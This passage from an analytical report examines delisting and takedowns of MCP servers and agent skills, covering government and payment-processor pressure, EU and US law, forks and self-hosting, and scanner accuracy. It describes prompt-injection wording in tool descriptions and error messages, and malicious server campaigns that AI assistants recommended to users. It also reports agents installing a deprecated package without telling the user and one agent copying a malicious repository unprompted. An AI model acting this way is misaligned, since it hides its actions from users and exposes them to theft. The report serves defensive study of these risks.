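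A remote MCP server is more like HKmap Live than ICEBlock, at least while clients accept servers by address. If a directory excludes the server, its developer loses the directory's recommendations and some convenience but can still reach users. The server would be much more like ICEBlock if an AI company allowed only catalog servers in its client. Even then, the company would control one assistant among several, whereas Apple controls every iPhone.

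Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, places the suit after two 2024 Supreme Court rulings on "jawboning", the use of informal pressure by officials to make private companies suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the court held that officials may not coerce companies in this way. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, it turned the plaintiffs away because they couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the platforms to remove content. The government similarly argues that Aaron merely assumes its criticism prompted Apple to act. By mid-November 2026, the court hearing Aaron's case had granted him nothing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

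The developer of Eyes Up, a related app that let people post videos of ICE activity, did better. Apple had removed the app in the same sweep, and its developer sued together with Kassandra Rosado, whose Facebook group on ICE sightings in Chicago had also disappeared. On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that they would probably win and granted a preliminary injunction. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), the ruling relied on the facts that Apple and Facebook had earlier reviewed and accepted the material, that they changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them, and that the officials then boasted about it. Alonso wrote that Bondi and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals, according to Indiana Public Media's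 *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026).

Because the injunction bound only the government, the judge could order officials to stop the pressure but couldn't make Apple or Facebook's owner, Meta, restore anything. In May he had officials notify both companies of his order. The government settled the case in November 2026, more than a year after the removal, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026).

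The same would presumably hold for an AI company that delisted a server under government pressure. The developer could sue the officials, but would first have to learn that they had intervened. Bondi announced her demand to the press, but a more discreet official would leave far less evidence. Even with her statements, it is unclear whether her department contacted Google. She testified that the department had spoken to both Apple and Google to have ICEBlock taken down, but ICEBlock had no Android version, and Google told Reuters that nobody from the department had approached it before it removed similar apps.

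### Payment companies and game stores

Pressure can also come from a company that the directory depends on. In July 2025, the online game stores Steam and itch.io restricted adult content because they feared losing payment services. The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game that itch.io had already banned in April. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, took its complaints about both stores to the companies that process their payments.

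404 Media reported that Steam, a much larger store than itch.io, changed its rules on July 15 to ban "certain kinds of adult content". On July 23, itch.io went further and hid every game with an adult label from its search and browse pages. It had little time to sort permitted games from forbidden ones, and its creators had no warning, according to GamingOnLinux's *Game store itch.io has deindexed adult content due to payment processor scrutiny* (2025). In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for the "sudden and disruptive" change.

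About a week later, itch.io began listing free adult games again. They involved no payments, so the processors had less reason to object. Paid games would return more slowly while talks with the processors continued, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

In a statement quoted in Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*, the store admitted that it was small beside Steam and had "limited ability to 'push back'". It said that losing PayPal or Stripe would have hurt every creator on the site, including those who made nothing for adults. A store in that position will remove too much, because it loses one creator's goodwill when it hides a game but could go out of business if it loses a payment processor.

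| Removal | Who asked for it | What the operator did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEBlock, October 2, 2025 | US Attorney General | Apple removed the app and rejected an appeal | Lawsuit undecided in mid-November 2026 |
| Eyes Up, October 2025 | US officials, as the judge found likely | Apple removed the app | Injunction against officials in April 2026, settlement in November |
| Steam's adult games, July 15, 2025 | Payment companies, after a campaign | Steam banned certain kinds of adult content | Steam began removing games |
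| itch.io's adult games, July 23, 2025 | Payment companies, after a campaign | itch.io hid all of them from search | Free games relisted in about a week, paid games to follow slowly |

Itch.io hid games in a way that resembles the delisting of an MCP server. People who already owned a hidden game could still use it (GosuGamers, *Itch.io seeks alternative payment providers after adult content restrictions intensify*, 2025), but new customers couldn't find it by searching. Salesforce acted just as broadly after the Drift thefts, when it disabled all of Salesloft's integrations.

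Payment companies have less direct influence over AI tool directories, which mostly don't sell the tools they list. But an AI vendor that runs a directory still needs payment processors for its subscriptions, and Apple and Google to carry its phone apps. Any of these companies could object to a connector, though no such case is publicly known. A large AI company could probably resist better than itch.io did, but a small independent directory that rents its servers from one hosting company would be in much the same position as itch.io.

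### Notice, reasons and complaints under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people several rights that Aaron lacked in the United States when a service removes their content. The Act applies to services that store users' material, and it adds duties for "online platforms", which also show that material to the public. If a tool directory falls under the Act, a developer in the EU who loses a listing can rely on these rights.

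The service must send the developer a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. It must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the service relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to contest it. This duty covers hiding or demoting an entry as well as removing it. Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and a qualified person must supervise the response. A developer who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

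The DSA lets the platform choose most of its own rules. Anthropic could keep its ban on software that moves money, but it would have to apply the ban carefully, objectively and proportionately. The law also requires more of officials than US practice did with ICEBlock. When a European authority orders a service to act against illegal content, the order must state its legal basis and reasons, and the service must inform the person affected.

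The DSA's requirements are clearer than which tool directories it covers. A vendor's public catalog looks much like an app store, and the European Commission already treats Apple's and Google's app stores as very large online platforms. The official MCP Registry also shows other people's entries to the public, but the DSA covers services normally provided for payment, and a free registry maintained by volunteers may not qualify. Small companies don't have to offer the complaint procedure. An employer's allowlist is private and almost certainly falls outside the platform rules. It is also unclear whether the DSA applies when a client blocks a server that somebody added by address, because the server's developer may never have given the vendor any content to restrict.

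The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition and applies only to companies the European Commission has named as gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies for a given service if it has very high revenue or market value and the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. A gatekeeper that runs an app store must admit business users on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and publish those terms along with a way to settle disputes. It may not rank its own products above a rival's without a fair reason. A gatekeeper that makes an operating system must let people install apps from outside its own store, which is why Apple allows other app stores on iPhones in the EU.

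A connector catalog could fall under the DMA's rules on app stores or its rules on virtual assistants. The law defines an app store as an intermediary for software applications, and it is debatable whether a server on somebody else's machine counts as an "application". It defines virtual assistants as software that handles requests and gives access to other services, which describes Claude or ChatGPT with connectors rather well. The duty of fair admission applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to virtual assistants. A gatekeeper for an assistant would instead have to let outside services work with the same features as its own services do, subject to proportionate security measures. The category would therefore matter a good deal to a developer whose server the vendor had removed.

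No regulator, court or scholar appears to have applied either law to a directory of MCP servers, so all of this remains open.

### Protection for removals in the United States

US law mostly protects the company that removes something. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability when they restrict, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A related clause shields those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, which might include a client with a built-in denylist. Neither clause requires the company to give reasons or offer an appeal. A directory operator can usually also rely on its own terms.

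In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the protection does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's software in order to harm competition. Enigma Software had sued Malwarebytes, a rival maker of security software, for flagging its programs as potentially unwanted. The ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether Malwarebytes meant to harm competition. The case is closer to AI tools than the app store and game store precedents are, because it concerns one program blocking another. The developer of the invoice server could cite it against an AI company that blocked his server to favour its own bookkeeping feature, but he would need evidence of that motive. US courts do not appear to have considered the question for AI tool directories.

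### What users lose when nobody enforces

People who want stronger directories reply that weak ones cause harm too, and to users who had no part in the dispute. When an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift to access Salesforce customers' data, he took more records each day until the companies acted. If the invoice server starts copying its users' keys, a developer's right to be heard before the directory acts would give him, or whoever had hijacked his account, extra days to collect them.

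A catalog can reinstate a developer it suspended by mistake, but it cannot retrieve invoices stolen because it acted too late. This is a good argument for suspending first and hearing the developer afterwards when the danger is theft. The argument is much weaker when the supposed danger is vague, as with content that "can be used" to cause harm, or when the suspension lasts so long that the developer loses his customers.

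Directory operators also shouldn't ignore governments altogether. A security agency may be the first to learn that a server is stealing data, and an operator who refused to listen would fail the directory's users. Judge Alonso's distinction between demanding and requesting applies here. An official who passes on evidence leaves the operator to judge it, unless the official also hints at prosecution.

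The reply justifies the power to remove servers quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasons secret or the decision permanent.

### Reasons, appeals and time limits

Published reasons would help most if operators chose them from a few fixed categories, such as malware, a policy breach, a legal order, an informal government request or the developer's own wish. The official registry's "deleted" status has no such categories. With them, users would know whether to uninstall the server, and outsiders could notice if an AI company kept removing tools that competed with its own products. Apple already reports how many apps it removes at governments' request. According to the EFF complaint, Apple reported more than 1,700 removals for foreign governments in 2024 and had never reported one for the US government.

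Full disclosure could help attackers if a server has an unrepaired flaw. The operator can publish the category at once and the technical explanation after the repair. It should show the developer the evidence before the repair, under a promise of confidentiality if necessary, because Aaron's experience shows that an appeal is of little use without that evidence.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who didn't make the first decision, and the official registry's four active members could hardly staff a separate panel. Several directories might share a panel, as European platforms can share an outside dispute body. The shared panel would also be more independent than any single directory could be.

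Time limits address the worst feature of the ICEBlock case, a removal with no set end. Suppose an operator receives a credible report that the invoice server steals keys. The operator hides the server and blocks new calls the same day, tells the developer why, and has 14 days to confirm or dismiss the report. If it does neither, the suspension ends. Asana kept its faulty server offline for about 12 days, so 14 days is realistic for some repairs, but not all.

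Ending a suspension automatically is risky because a malicious server would come back if the reviewers were slow. One solution is to let the operator extend the suspension, but only if a second person signs a dated, public reason each time. A determined company could still keep a rival out for months, but it would have to give a new explanation every two weeks, which a court or competition authority could later compare with the evidence.

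## What a removal reaches when servers are copied, self-hosted or added by address

The good or harm a removal does depends on how many users it reaches. If a catalog drops the invoice server but most of the server's users keep using it, the removal neither protects them nor does the developer much harm. People who trust vendor catalogs expect most users to give up on a server they can't find there, while those who would rather cancel credentials expect the same code to return at another address or under another name.

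Researchers have good evidence that copies and repeated listings are common. They know much less about how many people use them.

### 414,733 records and 124,267 projects

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, measured how often public directories list the same code. They used software to collect 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces and looked up the code repository (the online folder that holds a program's source code) behind each record. They discarded records whose repository was missing, empty or held only documentation, which left 368,754 listings. After merging the listings that led to the same repository and downloading the code, they had 124,267 distinct projects.

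The average project therefore has about three listings, though not necessarily in three different marketplaces. The Chinese site mcpmarket.cn had 134,905 valid listings, more than the number of distinct projects across all 17 marketplaces, so many of its listings must be repeats. At the other extreme, Cline's marketplace had 199 records.

Because the count merges by repository, a copy of the invoice server in somebody else's repository counts as a second project, so the total includes an unknown number of copies of the same program. The count covers only projects with publicly readable code, which excludes private servers and many of the remote servers that companies run for their customers. The 17 marketplaces also don't include the official MCP Registry or the catalogs of Anthropic and OpenAI.

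Deleting a server's entry from one directory may leave entries for it in others. The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (February 2026) described a doctored copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring that installed password-stealing software. The attackers had submitted it to the directory MCP Market, which still listed it when the article appeared. A directory can also show a warning about a server while continuing to list it. Drio's *DEPRECATED*, a directory page from 2026, gives "DEPRECATED – do not use" as a server's purpose and then explains how to install it.

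Even if every directory removed a server, users could often find another that does the same job. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools from the code and grouped those that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. They found at least one alternative for 98.5% of the tools and at least 20 for 74.1%. For example, 18 tools from different servers send email through Gmail. When the researchers checked a sample of pairs of tools from the same group, 85% were comparable, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

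Whether these alternatives are a problem depends on the reason for the removal. If a server steals keys, its users benefit from being able to switch to one that doesn't. But someone who wants to stop AI systems from sending email achieves almost nothing by removing one of 18 tools, whereas Google could refuse requests from all of them. Removing a tool has more effect when nothing similar exists, and nearly a quarter of the 58,915 capabilities the researchers identified had only one tool.

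### Servers that agents remember

A server's listings don't show how people came to use it. No company or researcher appears to have published the share of tool calls, or even of connections, that began in a directory. Anthropic says millions of people use its directory's connectors every day, but it gave no figure for custom connectors. Download counts from npm don't show how users found a server either, since they may have learned the package's name from a directory, a tutorial or a colleague.

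Some of the best evidence of another route comes from Glow Labs, a security company's research group. In November 2026 it reported a pattern it calls MCPhantom, which it found in transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents. It looked at sessions in which the agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, one that its developers no longer maintain. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the server's name from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

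Glow Labs' 98% figure covers only sessions that involved a deprecated server, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore directories in general. A model's outdated memory is most likely to play a part in these sessions. An agent that consulted a well-kept catalog would usually have found a current server, and its session would not be in the sample. Help Net Security also doesn't report how many sessions there were. The figure helps explain why agents choose abandoned servers, but not how often they do.

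In one example, a developer who wanted to connect an agent to GitHub asked it to "set up a GitHub MCP". The agent chose an archived reference server from Anthropic instead of the server GitHub maintains. Glow Labs saw the same pattern in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

These servers were deprecated, not malicious, and nobody had tried to stop people from using them. They are still a risk because Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them that their maintainers don't plan to fix. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker who can get the agent to read their instructions could make it run any command on the user's machine. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

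In another session, the agent read on npm that a package was deprecated, but installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. A warning that the model may ignore is therefore a weak substitute for a check in the client's own software. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that clients refuse deprecated servers or at least warn about them, including those already installed. He adds that if only one client does this, "the others stay open". He thinks AI companies are unlikely to update their models to forget the old names, because of the cost.

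### What npm allows an owner to remove

The packages that Glow Labs counted had over 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025, although their maintainers had deprecated them. This figure doesn't show how many people used the packages, since one machine can download a package many times. OpenSSF's *Package deletion policies*, guidance from a foundation for open-source security, also warns that anyone can inflate such counts. Still, five of the packages were among npm's 100 most popular for MCP, so deprecation had not ended their use.

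The owner of a package can't always withdraw it. Under npm's rules, the owner may do so in the first 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must meet three conditions:

- No other package in the public registry depends on it.
- It had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.
- It has only one owner.

The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in one week, more than 600 times the limit. Before January 2020, npm decided requests to withdraw older packages case by case. It introduced the present conditions so that owners could withdraw such packages themselves (npm, 2020).

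The conditions protect people whose software would break if a package it needs disappeared, so the more people use a package, the harder it is for the owner to withdraw it. That is sensible for ordinary code, but it means the owner of an unsafe server is least able to withdraw it when the most people are exposed.

npm recommends deprecating packages that fail the conditions. The owner writes a warning that appears whenever someone downloads the package, and if the whole package is deprecated, npm also removes it from search results. This works much like delisting, since people who search npm for a GitHub server no longer see the old one, but a person or model that already has the name can still install it.

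These limits apply to owners. npm itself removes packages that contain malware, but Cohen found no case in which it had removed one for having vulnerabilities. If the invoice server began to steal keys, npm could therefore take it down for everyone who installs it from npm. npm would be unlikely to take the server down for having dangerous flaws or for letting an AI system pay invoices without asking.

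After an owner withdraws a whole package, nobody can install it from the registry, according to npm's *Unpublishing packages from the registry*. Other registries may keep it. npm's old post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* reported that several thousand mirrors, which are independent copies of the registry, received each new public package within two or three seconds. The number may have changed, and some mirrors may also copy removals.

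A takedown also applies to one package name at a time. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems, recorded a malicious package called "mcp-server-github", a name easily confused with the old GitHub server's, "@modelcontextprotocol/server-github". The malicious package sent details of the user's machine to someone else during installation. Removing it protects people and agents who get the name slightly wrong, but doesn't affect downloads of the original.

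### FakeGit and its 600 listings

Attackers have a reason to put malicious software in as many places as possible. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report from a company that sells a web browser for businesses, describes a campaign called FakeGit with about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, and offered connections to familiar services such as Gmail and Databricks. Their instructions told readers to download and run a file, which installed software that stole passwords and active logins.

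Island found more than 600 listings of these fake AI tools in public directories, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It also measured over 14 million downloads, but those came from about 200 repositories in the wider campaign, so they don't show how many people installed a fake MCP server.

Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the directories had collected them automatically. The difference matters because a directory that gathers its entries from GitHub might delete a fake server and add it again on its next pass, unless it keeps a record of removals.

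Some directories copied the attackers' instructions, including the download link. On Glama, for example, the page for a fake Gmail server linked to a malicious file stored on GitHub. If Glama had removed the page, the file would still have been available through GitHub and any other directory that linked to it. Removing the file from GitHub would have broken all of those links, so for a server like this, one takedown at the source does more than delisting in every directory. However, GitHub would have to repeat the takedown for hundreds of repositories.

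AI assistants also found the fake tools by searching. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a link to a free server for Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. Claude Code, asked to find a skill for writing video prompts, searched the web and found two repositories through an MCP marketplace and GitHub. It recommended the harmless one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused.

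Xakep's *7600 репозиториев на GitHub распространяют малварь SmartLoader* (2026), an article in a Russian computer security magazine, adds that in one test Claude Code copied a malicious repository to the test machine by itself, then judged the files suspicious and stopped before running them. These are single runs without a success rate, so they show only that an agent can reach a fake server this way.

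Island advises companies to build a catalog of reviewed tools, because the campaign depends on open search and a trusted catalog "removes its audience". This works only if agents use only the catalog. An agent that can also search the web may find the malicious repository even if no directory lists it.

### Servers copied straight from GitHub

In a case from November 2026, the security company Apiiro found two fake MCP servers that claimed to help traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, part of an operation it calls MIOU. A user had to copy one of the servers from GitHub and set up an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to start it, which didn't require a directory of AI tools.

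The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that in Apiiro's test the malware ran as soon as the server started, before the agent called any tool. Checking every tool call would therefore not have stopped it. An allowlist could have, because a client that enforces one refuses to start an unapproved server.

The attackers published fake MCP servers on GitHub but nothing on npm or PyPI, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), so those two registries had nothing to remove. Apiiro counted 36 live GitHub repositories, most of them offering software other than MCP servers, such as trading bots. GitHub had removed 17 by November 26, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

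MIOU still depended on a kind of list, GitHub's search results. One of its repositories ranked first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run there, helped by fake accounts and automated activity. Because GitHub both hosts the code and runs the search, deleting a repository removes the code and its search listing together. Removal from GitHub is therefore more effective than removal from any MCP directory, at least against code that people copy from GitHub. But anyone who had already copied a server would keep it.

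The harm that a faster removal would have prevented is hard to estimate. When users copied a cryptocurrency address, the attackers' software replaced it with one of the attackers' own, and those wallets received about $49,900 from February onward. Apiiro didn't publish the number of victims, and the amount received doesn't measure their losses.

Taking down the original repository may also leave copies behind. In another 2026 campaign, TrojanPony, an attacker published altered versions of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code. GitHub users can copy an MCP server's repository in the same way, though this campaign did not involve MCP servers. The attacker's account later disappeared, but 413 copies of its repositories remained online, according to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos*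 (2026) reports that the directory skills.sh still listed one on November 29, three days after the security company AIR documented the campaign.

A fork is a copy that can be changed separately from the original. Many forks are harmless or useful. A developer might fork one of the abandoned reference servers to repair its flaws. But attackers can also fork legitimate code. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes how one took the mail company Postmark's public server, added a line that sent him copies of users' emails, and published the result on npm under the same name. Anyone who wants to remove a fork has to identify it separately from the original.

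### Four users of the invoice server

Suppose the invoice server is still available both as an npm package and as a hosted copy at a web address. A new user looks for tools in one vendor's catalog. A connected user already uses the hosted copy and has valid tokens for the accounting service. A third user saved the hosted copy's address months ago and has to log in again before using it. A fourth runs her own modified copy of the source code on her laptop, with a personal key from the accounting service.

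The table rests on these assumptions:

- Each intervention happens alone.
- The catalog's operator removes the entry but doesn't disconnect anyone.
- All four people use the same client, and an administrator controls its rules.
- The administrator blocks the server with a denylist containing the hosted copy's address and the package's launch command.
- The accounting service cancels every token it issued to the server's registered app and refuses to issue more, but it leaves personal keys alone.

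| Intervention | New user | Connected user | User with a saved address | User running a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting in the catalog | Doesn't find the server there | Keeps access | Can log in and connect | Keeps access |
| Blocking in the client | Can't add the server | Loses access when the client next loads it | Can't connect | Keeps access, because the fork has a different command |
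| Revocation at the accounting service | Can add the server but not log in | Loses access at the next check or when the token expires | Can't log in | Keeps access through her own key |
| Removing the package from npm | Can't install the package, but can use the hosted copy | Keeps access | Can log in and connect | Keeps access |
| Shutting down the hosted copy | Can install the package, but can't use the hosted copy | Loses access | Can't connect | Keeps access |

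Delisting a server affects only new users, and only those who don't look for it elsewhere. If the server steals keys, users who are already connected are in the most danger, and removing the catalog entry or the npm package doesn't help them. Salesforce and Salesloft faced the same problem with the Drift app.

Under these assumptions, none of the five interventions stops the fork, but either of two changes would. If the administrator used an allowlist based on commands and addresses instead of a denylist, the client would refuse the fork because nobody had approved it. The accounting service could also cancel the fork user's personal key, if it could connect the key to the fork. At home, where no administrator controls the client, only cancelling the key would work.

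Similarly, if the connected user had installed the package on his own computer, shutting down the hosted copy wouldn't affect him. Removing the package from npm would only stop his updates, which would be inconvenient if the server is legitimate but would protect him from harmful updates if it's malicious.

Probably few people run a fork, because they need the source code, enough skill to change it and their own credentials. But one capable person can do the work for everyone else by publishing the fork under a new name with simple instructions. The fork is then a new server with its own users, both new and already connected, and the catalog's operator, the administrator and the accounting service have to start again.

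### Agents that can do without a server

An MCP server mostly translates between a model and a service. An agent that can run commands can often send requests to the service directly or use a command-line program the service provides. An agent with a browser can use the service's website as a customer would. Perplexity's shopping assistant works this way, so no MCP server was involved when Amazon objected to it.

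Removing the invoice server takes away a convenient route to the invoices, but such an agent may still be able to reach them. Its access depends more on whether it can still use the customer's credentials, such as an open login in the browser or a key saved on the computer. Without them, it has no better chance than a stranger of getting the invoices through the accounting service's website.

If a user asks which invoices are overdue and the usual server is missing, an agent with no hostile purpose might look for another way to answer, as it would if a file had moved. Neither Glow Labs nor Island appears to have tested what agents do after somebody removes a tool they were using, but their findings make this behaviour plausible, because the agents supplied package names or found repositories that the user hadn't named.

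Companies can restrict these routes too. A client may ask for the user's approval before it runs each command, or run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. A service can limit what each login can do. But these controls are separate from a list of permitted MCP servers, so an administrator who blocks a server needs to check whether the agent can still reach the same data through its other permissions. A plain chat assistant without a browser or command line may have no other route, so removing the server could cut off its access completely.

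### What would show how far removals reach

AI companies already hold much of the missing evidence. Anthropic's cloud handles calls to both listed and custom connectors in Claude's website and apps, so the company could publish how many calls go to each type. Calls would be a better measure than connections, because many people connect a tool once and never use it again. For local servers, a client could record whether the user picked the server from a catalog, the user added it by hand, or an agent chose it. These records would still miss people who first read about a server in one company's directory and then typed its address into another company's product.

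A record of what happened after an actual removal would be even more useful. Suppose 500 people a week connect to the invoice server for the first time, and a large catalog then delists it. If the number falls to 50, most newcomers had depended on the catalog, but if it falls only to 450, most were coming from elsewhere. The server's developer could publish these figures without the catalog's help. Front could publish similar figures from before and after its server was listed, since the server already worked in Claude before Anthropic listed it.

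The catalog's operator could also track the users who were connected when a server was removed from the catalog. After a month, it could report how many still used the same server, how many had moved to a fork or a similar tool, and how many had stopped. To identify forks, it would have to compare code, since a fork can have a new name and repository. Tang and colleagues have already downloaded the code of 124,267 projects, so they could at least estimate how many are near-copies. To detect agents that had switched to a browser or command line, researchers would also need records from the services.

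How to judge these results depends on the removal's purpose. If a server steals keys, a removal that reaches 95% of its users prevents most of the thefts. If the removal is meant to stop AI systems from doing something dangerous, the remaining 5% may include the people who most want that done, and one of them can publish a fork for the others to use.

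## Whether reviewers can find the servers that should be removed

A directory can remove a harmful server only after somebody has recognised it as harmful. Reviewers can verify who published a server, examine its code and tool descriptions, and check later for changes. None of these checks replaces the others, because a developer with a verified identity may still publish malware, and a server that was safe when first reviewed may later become harmful.

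Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and nearly all of it concerns malware or coding mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether reviewers can spot a legitimate server that gives an AI system too much power.

### Who controls the server

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined whether the developers named in directories still controlled their servers. From a list of 27 registries, Li and Gao chose five that were large, displayed all their servers and accepted submissions from users: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP and Smithery. They added npm and collected 67,057 servers in June and July 2025, before the official MCP Registry opened.

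Every registry except Smithery and npm holds only links to servers, nearly always on GitHub. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links to servers that the registries still listed as active. In 212 of these, the developer's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register its name and publish a different server at the old location. In another 304 cases, the developer had changed account names and the link worked only because GitHub forwarded visitors. That forwarding ends if a stranger takes the old name and recreates the repository. Verifying each developer at submission would not have revealed either problem.

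The researchers also found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked, in sample settings that developers had posted on mcp.so. Anyone who copied a working token could have altered the owner's server under the owner's name. On npm, they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only by an addition such as the ending "-mcp". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many are probably legitimate, since two people may each write a connector for the same service, but a reviewer can't tell from the name which one is official.

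These figures count opportunities for an attack, not actual attacks. Li and Gao also submitted no test servers, so they inferred weak vetting from what the registries listed and did not observe a registry accepting a server it should have refused.

In 2026, OX Security, which sells security products, looked for a similar weakness in 15,465 listed servers with 5,095 distinct host names. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article that OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan contributed to The Hacker News, reports that about 2.3% of the names no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the buyer would then receive requests from any agent still set up to call the old server. The buyer could presumably also pass the official registry's ownership check, because the check tests who controls the domain now.

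OX also reports that 15.6% of the host names led to machines outside the United States. This matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it isn't a sign of malice.

Bustan goes further, claiming that OX found "no guardrails and no review" in the marketplaces. His article mentions five registries, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, names only three: the official registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry. Bustan's claim fits the official registry, whose maintainers promise almost no moderation, but GitHub's staff admit new servers by hand. Figures on hosting and domains don't measure how carefully they decide which to admit.

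### What the code and descriptions reveal

Li and Gao wrote a program, MCPInspect, that downloads a server's code, searches it for risky patterns, and checks whether those patterns occur inside a tool that a model can call. It flagged 833 servers as vulnerable. The researchers checked 41 by hand and found four false alarms, but did not measure how many vulnerable servers the program missed. The total is the sum of counts from four registries, so it may include some servers more than once.

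MCPInspect also flagged 18 servers whose tool descriptions contained wording that might manipulate a model. Most were demonstrations of the danger, and five came from developers who had apparently overlooked a risk. This kind of search covers only text that a server displays in advance. A reviewer who reads only a tool's description would miss misleading instructions in its error messages, which often worked better in the researchers' tests than instructions in the description. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

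Scanners do well at finding known kinds of coding flaw. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that analyses a server's code and then tries to trigger any suspected flaw. In its developers' own test, it found 120 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others. The ten it missed had kinds of flaw it didn't yet cover.

Malware is harder to find because its author hides it and because legitimate tools do many of the same things. For example, a backup tool and data-stealing malware both send files to another machine. The best recent measurements concern skills for AI agents, not MCP servers. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) both tested a scanner from Cisco and reported very different results.

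| Test | Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco, with a tuned alert threshold | 91% | 55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco, with fixed settings | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | A simple classifier trained on the words in skills | 95.6% | 62.4% |

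The two tests show that a scanner's detection rate can be almost meaningless without its false-alarm rate and a description of the test. They don't show which setting is better, because they used different skills as well as different settings. None of these detectors both caught most malicious skills and passed most harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner didn't solve the false-alarm problem.

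In a large directory, checking false alarms soon becomes most of a reviewer's work. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analysed 66,157 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, and confirmed 627 as malicious. If Cisco's scanner performed there as it did in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, it would catch about 570 of the 627 and flag about 36,000 other skills. At the rates in *MaliciousSkillBench*, it would flag only about 720 other skills but catch only about 16 of the 627.

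*From Instructions to Exploits* avoided this problem by working in stages. It used its own analysis program to narrow the collection to 2,473 candidates, which were then run and reviewed by hand. This is feasible for a single study, but a marketplace has to repeat the work for each day's new skills and for new versions of old ones.

All of these tests would treat an invoice server that openly pays invoices as harmless. Some of ClawHub's newer checks come closer to assessing what an AI system should be allowed to do. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that SkillSpector tended to flag overly broad instructions and exposed credentials when VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, flagged nothing. ClawHub also had a language model judge each skill on five points. In June 2026, many software engineering skills still lacked clear limits on their instructions or reasonable requirements for access.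 A reviewer who wants to exclude payment tools could start by reading the tool list, which is easier than finding hidden malware if the developer describes the tools truthfully.

### ClawHub's malicious skills

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in large numbers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old. The attackers presented an extra program as a requirement for many of the skills, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

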